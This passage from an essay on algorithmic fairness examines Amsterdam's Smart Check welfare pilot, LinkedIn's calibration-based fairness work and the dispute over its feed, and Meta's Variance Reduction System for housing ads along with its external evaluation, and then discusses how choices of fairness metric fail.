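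The city did much of what a responsible organisation should do. It chose a metric for a reason, tested it before and during use, and stopped when the results were bad. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that you can only really establish discrimination once it has happened, and that preventing fraud might be better than hunting for it. Her first point is a good argument for small pilots, though people in a pilot can still face real investigations.

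### LinkedIn's two kinds of fairness

LinkedIn uses AI to rank job candidates for recruiters, suggest people to connect with and decide whose posts appear in users' feeds. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), its staff explain how the company divides fairness into two parts. The engineers who build the models are responsible for "equal AI treatment". The teams that design the products are responsible for "product equity", a broader effort to help disadvantaged groups.

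When a system distributes something scarce, such as a place near the top of a recruiter's list, equal treatment means calibration, which LinkedIn calls predictive parity. When it distributes nothing scarce, as when it recommends jobs to a user, it has to meet a minimum standard of quality for each group.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues give the example of a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If 20% of the qualified people are women, the model has treated everyone equally. The company can still tell the recruiter that women are underrepresented and suggest broader search criteria, or rearrange the list so that every page has the same mix as the qualified candidates. These are product decisions, and according to the paper, engineers should not make them because they cannot be expected to know enough about the setting in which people use a product.

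The paper admits that this approach may preserve the status quo and even harm underrepresented groups, and calls it a "conscious choice". If few people from a group have used the platform, the model gives them low scores, so other users rarely see them and little evidence emerges that the scores were wrong. The paper proposes using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who might be qualified but about whom there is little data. In its example, a user who once got recommendations for 75 men and 25 women might eventually get 75 men and 40 women, so more women would be recommended without reducing the number of men.

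LinkedIn tested equal treatment on "People Also Viewed", a list of profiles similar to the one a user is looking at. Women with a given score attracted more connections than men with the same score, so the model scored women too low. The gap was 13.3%. Engineers first tried to close it without using gender, but adding other information about members left a gap of at least 10.7%. Adjusting the scores by gender eliminated the gap on past data.

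The company then compared the two versions on real users. The adjusted scores narrowed the gap and increased activity on recommended profiles by 2%. The team also checked for harassment, because the change would show women's profiles to more people. With the adjusted scores, women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, compared with 20.3% under the original scores. They also replied to slightly fewer messages and reported slightly fewer requests as unwanted. The comparison is rough, because the same woman's profile could appear in both versions, but it is a sensible check for a harm that calibration does not measure.

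### The dispute over LinkedIn's feed

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing their names, photographs or gender settings to see whether more people would read their posts. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes some of the results. Lucy Ferguson became "Luke" for a day, and her posts appeared 818% more often than in the previous week. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reached 220% more people. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to the site now treating her as a Black man.

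These experiments are weak evidence. A post's audience can vary a lot from day to day, and people with striking results are more likely to publish them. Heavy users had also been complaining for months that fewer people were seeing their posts, as Davis (2025) reports in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied that the feed does not use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post, but uses signals such as a person's position, industry, network and activity. Hinchliffe accepts that this is probably true but points out that men would still have an advantage, because these signals reflect a business world in which men have one.

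Jain's reply addresses disparate treatment, but the complaint is at least partly about disparate impact. The reply also doesn't show that the feed meets the company's own standard. The 2023 paper lists the feed among the systems that should be calibrated for the people whose posts it ranks, and a system can ignore gender without being calibrated. The original model for "People Also Viewed", for example, did not use gender, but it underrated women by 13.3%. The company could give the women a better answer by publishing how well the feed's scores predict readers' interest in posts by women and by men.

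The answer would also need regular updating. In November 2026, Hutchinson reported in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that LinkedIn now uses a large language model to help decide which posts to show from people a user doesn't follow. The model turns things such as texts or profiles into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software can compare. An embedding could reflect a woman's gender through her choice of words or career history even if nobody entered her gender. A calibration test of an older system would not show whether the new one underrates women.

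### Meta's housing advertisements

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook's owner, Meta, uses software to decide which of those people see it. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that this software discriminated in housing advertisements by race, sex and other traits. Meta settled at once. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty available under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

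The settlement measures impressions, meaning the number of times an advertisement appears on someone's screen. For each housing advertisement, Meta compares a group's share of its impressions with the group's share of all the advertising that eligible people saw in the previous 30 days:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of all advertising − share of this advertisement|

If women saw 50% of all advertising but accounted for 60% of the impressions of one housing advertisement, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points, which is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from women to men. This measure is a form of demographic parity because it doesn't depend on who is looking for a home. Meta uses the sex that users report but estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

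In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed how many advertisements had to stay within two limits:

| | At least 300 impressions | At least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Advertisements compete in an auction every time an advertising space appears on someone's screen, and Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf. The new system raises the bid for people in a group that has seen too little of the advertisement, or lowers it for people in a group that has seen too much. The advertiser cannot see these adjustments.

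Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures. This confirms the arithmetic but could not reveal an error in the underlying data.

### What happened to the people who should have seen the advertisements

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as insurance, university courses and hair care, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the system brought it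 below 5%. The variance by sex was below 5% in most cases even without the system.

Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on. The audiences of those advertisements were therefore likely to be close to the estimate, which makes the system look slightly better than it may be. Their findings about how many people saw the advertisements do not depend on the estimate.

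On average, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and reaching each person cost 12% more. Meta's software tended to show the advertisement for the hair product to Black women. In four of six tests of that advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it, which is a case of levelling down.

Imana and colleagues also show that Meta could meet the targets without helping many people. An advertisement that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for men and women. Every advertisement also counts the same, however many people see it. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so Meta could exempt the largest advertisements and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta has done this. The advocacy group Upturn (2025) makes the same criticisms.

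Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43–44% of its audience. With a job or credit label, they made up 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without the system. The test used only one advertisement, shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference.

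The U.S. Department of Justice said the court's oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, and its settlement with Meta (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) allowed for an extension. If the oversight was not extended, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to it.

### How the choices fail

Sometimes nobody has chosen the metric. This shows when staff justify it by pointing to a company standard or an earlier project, as the specialists Luo and colleagues described often do. LinkedIn chose calibration deliberately, but an engineer on a new product there inherits it as the default. The 2023 paper supports the choice by noting that it is consistent with Microsoft's general standard. It also reports that Google's published approach tries to close gaps in false positive rates. Two companies with similar products could treat their users differently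 because of decisions that neither product team made. The list of groups to compare can also be a default, as in Amsterdam, which chose its metric carefully but never applied it to parents.

A conception of fairness can also guide a decision without anyone stating it precisely. One way to uncover it is to describe a case in which the system meets its target in an absurd way, and ask the people who set the target whether they are satisfied. Presumably neither Meta nor the Justice Department thinks that showing an advertisement to one woman 100 times is as good as showing it to 100 women. If they had written down that each group should have the same chance of learning about a home, they would have had a reason to count people instead of impressions. If Amsterdam had written down whether blameless applicants or whole groups should bear equal burdens, it would have known which denominator to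 use.

Disagreement about fairness can become an excuse for not deciding. None of the three organisations openly argued that it could do nothing because fairness is contested, but an organisation can also postpone a decision silently, by continuing an existing practice without requiring it to meet the standard that its proposed replacement failed. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its bias and then returned to caseworkers whose bias it had also measured. Stopping was reasonable because the software was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors, but repeatedly postponing the report on the caseworkers is harder to defend. LinkedIn's division of labour carries a similar risk, because engineers can truthfully say that they have met their standard while the product teams have no comparable number to meet.

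An organisation may also meet its metric while shifting the harm elsewhere. Meta's system made audiences more balanced by showing advertisements to fewer people, and Amsterdam's reweighting helped migrants but increased the disparity for parents. Measuring the gap between the corrected groups reveals neither problem, so someone also has to check the totals and the groups left out of the correction. Guidehouse was poorly placed to notice the first problem because Meta did not have to give it cost information. LinkedIn did better by checking whether women were receiving more unwanted messages.

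The last failure is making a choice that nobody outside the organisation can reopen. When people have no way to challenge a system, they tend to investigate it themselves however they can. Women on LinkedIn did this by changing their names, and Imana and colleagues had to buy advertisements. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council could only advise, and the elected city council learned of the project in the month the pilot was originally due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members, complained that the council was being informed when it should have been discussing what counts as bias.

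Amsterdam was more open with outside investigators. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The reporters had to trust these figures, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. Even so, the arrangement let outsiders apply metrics that the city had rejected, which a published decision record alone would not have allowed.

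### Whether argument made the systems fairer

If Gallie's last condition holds, open argument between rival views should improve matters somewhat. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council got the city to drop age and other variables, but nobody has shown that this spread the software's mistakes more equally. The journalists who compared several metrics found the problem with parents, but only after the pilot had ended.

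The argument about Meta's system led Imana and colleagues to a possible improvement: splitting an advertiser's budget instead of adjusting bids. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. They found it because they rejected the idea that balanced impressions were enough, but supporters of that idea could adopt the method without giving anything up. It will help people looking for homes only if Meta uses it or a court requires Meta to.

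The people involved in Amsterdam's welfare process disagree about what would count as an improvement, so it is hard to say whether the process improved. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, had distrusted Smart Check from the start and was not surprised when it failed. She also thought the caseworkers had always discriminated. Berkers regretted that the city had gone back to the caseworkers.
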